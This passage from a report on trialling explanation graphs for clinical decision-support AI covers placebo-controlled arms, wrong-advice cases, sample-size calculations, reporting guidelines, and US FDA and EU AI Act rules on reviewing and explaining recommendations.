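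A graph can also fail the dependence check because the model already contains the same medical knowledge, so the team should first rule out this redundancy using the methods described earlier. If the graph still fails, the hospital should not present it as the reason for the answer. It could show the graph as reference material instead, but that would be a different product and would need its own trial.

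### Four versions of the same advice

Each clinician is randomly assigned to one of four arms and sees 20 cases. The recommendation is the same in every arm, word for word, and comes from saved output instead of a live model. Otherwise one format might do better only because its advice was right more often, which was a problem in the radiology experiment. For a patient with high blood pressure, the arms could look like this:

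- **Answer alone:** "Start lisinopril."
- **Prose:** the answer, with the lisinopril chain written out in a sentence or two.
- **Correct graph:** the answer, with the same chain drawn as a graph.
- **Placebo graph:** the answer, with a medically true chain of the same size that has no bearing on the choice of drug.

If the patient also has hay fever, the placebo graph could be:

pollen → mast cell activation → histamine release → nasal swelling → congestion

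A placebo graph uses a detail from the patient's record so that it looks relevant. A graph about an unrelated disease would probably make clinicians distrust the system. A specialist should check that no placebo graph accidentally contains clues to the right answer, and the team should tell participants about the placebo graphs afterwards. Nobody should use these graphs with real patients.

| Comparison | What it isolates |
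|---|---|
| Prose and answer alone | The effect of giving reasons, including the extra reading |
| Correct graph and prose | The effect of drawing the reasons instead of writing them |
| Correct graph and placebo graph | The effect of relevant content, when both groups see a graph |
| Placebo graph and answer alone | The effect of adding any medical-looking graph |

The main comparison should usually be between the correct graph and the prose, because prose is the obvious alternative. This comparison is fair only if both contain the same claims. A colleague who hasn't seen the graph can check this by trying to draw it from the prose. Both formats should also have the same colours, links and interactive features.

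The placebo graph tests whether clinicians respond to a graph's content or only to its presence. If they follow wrong advice more often with the placebo graph than with the answer alone, its appearance is persuading them. If the correct graph does no better than the placebo, they may not be reading it closely, and the hospital would have little reason to show it.

This comparison can't show whether faithfulness itself helps, because the two graphs also differ in relevance. To test that, the team would need a fifth arm with a relevant, medically correct graph of reasons that the model did not use.

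### Wrong advice and first judgements

In an ordinary sample of 20 cases, a good system might be wrong only once or twice, which is too few errors to measure over-reliance. The team could instead choose 12 cases with correct advice and eight with wrong advice, and present them in random order. The system's real errors are better than invented ones, which may be unusually easy to spot.

The graph in the third arm counts as correct if its arrows are right, even when the advice is wrong. For example, the lisinopril chain is accurate for a pregnant patient, even though she should not take the drug. A case like this tests whether the graph distracts clinicians from a factor it leaves out. Some of the system's other errors will involve a false arrow. The team should include a few of these, with the same false claim in the prose, but report them separately, because spotting a false claim is a different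 task from noticing a missing factor.

Advice that is wrong 40% of the time is much worse than a hospital would accept, and clinicians may become more suspicious as the trial goes on. The team should therefore report clinicians' accuracy separately for cases with correct advice and cases with wrong advice. It can then weight the two results by the system's real error rate to estimate overall accuracy in ordinary use, although this doesn't correct for the extra suspicion.

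Each clinician gives her own answer before seeing the advice in a random half of her cases, so the team can tell whether the advice changed her mind. Requiring a first answer in every case would make the trial less like a clinic where the advice appears immediately, and committing to an answer first may itself make clinicians more critical. Using a random half also lets the team measure that effect. The random selection should include half of the cases with correct advice and half of those with wrong advice, so that each clinician gives a first answer in six correct-advice cases and four wrong-advice cases.

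Clinicians can't be blinded to the format, but anyone who marks their free-text answers can be. The team should also record time and confidence, and balance the arms by clinicians' specialty and experience.

### How many clinicians

Suppose that clinicians are right 65% of the time with prose, and the team wants to be able to detect a rise to 75% with the graph. The usual formula for the number of assessments in each arm is

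n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>) + p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>))]² ÷ (p<sub>2</sub> − p<sub>1</sub>)²

where p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub> are the two accuracies and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided 5% significance level. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. Here n = (1.270 + 0.542)² ÷ 0.01, or about 329.

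But the formula assumes that every assessment is independent. Twenty answers from one clinician are less informative than single answers from 20 clinicians, because a good diagnostician tends to do well throughout. If the correlation between answers from the same clinician is 0.05, the team must multiply the sample by

1 + (20 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.95

This gives about 642 assessments, or 33 clinicians per arm and 132 in total. To allow for 10% dropping out, the team would recruit 37 per arm. The correlation of 0.05 is an assumption, which a small pilot could replace with a rough estimate.

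Other goals need more clinicians. Except where stated, the table assumes the same correlation, power and significance level.

| Goal | Assessments per arm | Clinicians per arm |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a rise in accuracy from 65% to 75% | 642 | 33 |
| The same, if the correlation is 0.10 | 955 | 48 |
| The same, for three comparisons at a stricter level (5% ÷ 3) | 857 | 43 |
| Detect a rise in accuracy from 65% to 70% | 2,686 | 135 |
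| Detect a fall in following wrong advice from 50% to 40%, with eight wrong cases each | 524 | 66 |
| The same, with four wrong cases each | 447 | 112 |

Ten points is a large effect to expect from a change of format. In the study of school mathematics, the interactive graph was only five points better than interactive text. If the true difference is that small, a trial with 33 clinicians per arm will probably not detect it. The 95% confidence interval would extend about seven points either side of the result, so there could be a worthwhile benefit or a serious harm even if the trial found "no difference".

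Trials of over-reliance need more clinicians because only cases with wrong advice count. Even fewer assessments are usable if the team wants to measure how often wrong advice changed a correct first answer. Each clinician gives a first answer in only four of the wrong-advice cases. If 65% of those answers are right, each clinician provides 2.6 usable assessments on average, and an arm of 33 clinicians provides about 86. A trial of that size can detect only differences of roughly 20 percentage points or more, before allowing for the correlation within clinicians. A hospital concerned mainly with over-reliance should base its sample size on that outcome instead of overall accuracy.

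### When clinicians share cases

The calculation so far allows for differences between clinicians but not for differences between cases. If everyone sees the same 20 cases, one unusually persuasive graph can affect the whole arm. A suitable statistical model therefore has effects for both:

log-odds of a correct answer = arm + clinician + case + (arm × case)

The clinician effect accounts for differences in diagnostic skill, and the case effect accounts for some patients being harder to diagnose. The last term accounts for the possibility that a graph can help with one case and hinder with another. Leaving it out would make the result look more certain than it is, because the team wants the result to apply to future patients as well as the 20 in the trial.

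Recruiting more clinicians does not reduce the error that comes from the choice of cases. Suppose, for illustration, that the true effect of the graph varies between cases with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. With 20 cases, the choice of cases alone adds a standard error of 15 ÷ √20, or 3.4 points. The power of the trial with 33 clinicians per arm would fall from 80% to about 53%. If the team prepared 60 cases and gave each clinician a random 20, with the same mix of correct and wrong advice, power would be about 70%. Preparing more cases takes a lot of work, because each needs an agreed answer, matching prose and two graphs, but it may be a better use of money than recruiting more clinicians.

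### Reporting guidelines

If the graph does well with written cases, the next step is a small study in real care, without the placebo arm. *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) presents DECIDE-AI, a list of what researchers should report from such a study, with 17 items specific to AI and ten general ones. It treats the clinicians who use a system as study participants, because their experience can affect how well the system works. A comparison group is optional, since small early studies usually can't establish whether a system improves care and often focus on safety and how people use it.

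DECIDE-AI has no item on whether an explanation is interpretable. Vasey and colleagues discussed adding one but found no generally accepted way to measure interpretability, and some of their experts argued that an output could be clinically valuable without being interpretable. The group also left out users' trust for a similar reason. A team could follow the whole checklist without reporting whether its graph was faithful, or even whether clinicians understood it.

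*Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) presents CONSORT-AI, which adds 14 items to the general CONSORT checklist for randomised trials. Researchers must state which version of the algorithm they used, what it produced, and how its output contributed to decisions. They must also describe any analysis of the system's errors or explain why they did none. The glossary lists heat maps as a form of output, so graphs should count too. A good report would therefore include the graphs, state the version of the database behind them, and describe any training clinicians received in reading them. But no item requires researchers to report whether an explanation represents what produced the advice.

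CONSORT-AI extends the 2010 version of the general CONSORT checklist, which the *CONSORT 2025 statement* (2025) has since updated. A limited search found no matching update of CONSORT-AI, so researchers would need to use it together with the 2025 checklist. ECRIN's *CONSORT 2025 statement*, a summary from a European clinical research network, lists an extension for trials with several arms, which would suit the four-arm design.

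Both guidelines cover only how to report a trial, and Vasey and colleagues warn that following theirs is not a sign of good methods. Neither guideline requires the results of the correctness and dependence checks, but the team should publish them anyway. Otherwise, readers would know whether the graph helped clinicians but not how it did on those checks.

### US rules on reviewing a recommendation

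The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some decision-support software as a medical device. US law exempts software that meets four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals such as ECG traces.
2. It works with medical information about a patient or other medical information, such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional.
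4. It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" of a recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on it.

The fourth criterion applies only to software that seeks the exemption. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance issued on 29 January 2026, recommends that developers meet it by identifying the patient information the software uses, describing in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm, and showing what is known and unknown about the patient, including missing data. It also recommends showing clinicians the most important information first, with more detail available if they want it. Developers may also need to test whether users can review the basis of the software's recommendations.

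The lisinopril chain would not be enough, because it explains how the drug works but not which details of the patient's record the software used, whether a potassium result was missing, or what evidence supports the choice. In one of the FDA's examples, software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails the fourth criterion, partly because users can't see which variables influenced its recommendations. In another, a ranked list of depression treatments fails partly because users can't read the full clinical studies behind it.

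The mammogram example comes close to requiring faithfulness, because a list of influential variables is wrong if those variables had no influence. But the guidance does not recommend that developers test this by changing the variables, or show that a displayed chain of reasoning produced the answer. A clinician can also review a recommendation by checking the patient's case against a published guideline, which might justify the treatment even if the software chose it for another reason. A well-sourced graph could help her make this check even if it did not reflect how the software reached its recommendation.

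Even a perfect graph would not exempt every system from device requirements. Software that analyzes a scan fails the first criterion, however good its explanations are. The third criterion covers software that offers options. For software that recommends a single specific treatment, the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. A system that recommends only lisinopril for high blood pressure might not qualify, since several classes of drug suit most patients with the condition.

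Software for urgent decisions fails the FDA's fourth criterion because clinicians are unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA notes that people are also more prone to over-rely on automated suggestions when they are in a hurry. But according to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the agency still has not clarified which decisions count as time-critical. A trial that gives clinicians unlimited time would provide poor evidence that they can review a graph during a busy shift.

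The guidance is not binding, and developers may use other methods to meet the legal criteria.

### EU transparency duties

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, which include many medical devices that use AI. The main transparency rule, set out on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, requires these systems to be transparent enough for deployers, such as hospitals, to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Their instructions must cover accuracy, known risks, human oversight and, "where applicable", the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output.

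Article 13 does not require a graph or any other particular form of explanation, and it sets no test of faithfulness. A developer might comply by giving good information about accuracy, limits and appropriate use. One could still argue that an unfaithful graph breaches the article, because a hospital can't properly interpret an answer if the graph misstates the reasons for it.

These duties do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to two dates:

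- **2 December 2027** for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring and emergency patient triage.
- **2 August 2028** for AI in products covered by Annex I. FEDIL's *AI Act update*, from a Luxembourg business federation, names medical devices among these and gives their earlier deadline as 2 August 2027.

In general, the rules cover a system put on the market before its compliance date only if its design later changes significantly. But providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change, which could matter to public hospitals.

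The rules for medical devices may change again. A Commission proposal from December 2025 would make medical device law the primary framework for AI-enabled devices, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing in *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*.

The European Commission's *Article 86* page sets out a separate right for patients. If a decision based on an Annex III system significantly affects them, they can ask the deployer to explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. Most treatment advice falls outside this right because it is not an Annex III use. The Omnibus postpones the rules that classify systems as high-risk but does not list Article 86 among the postponed provisions, so the right's practical effect before December 2027 is unclear. A hospital could explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision without knowing how the model reached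 its output.

Another set of transparency duties, in Article 50, has applied since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission, providers must tell people when they are interacting with an AI system and add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content. Neither duty requires them to explain an answer.

A supplier could therefore meet the US criteria or the EU duties without testing whether its graph affected the model's answers. A hospital that wants this evidence should ask for it before buying and require the supplier to repeat the dependence check whenever it updates the model or the graph database.
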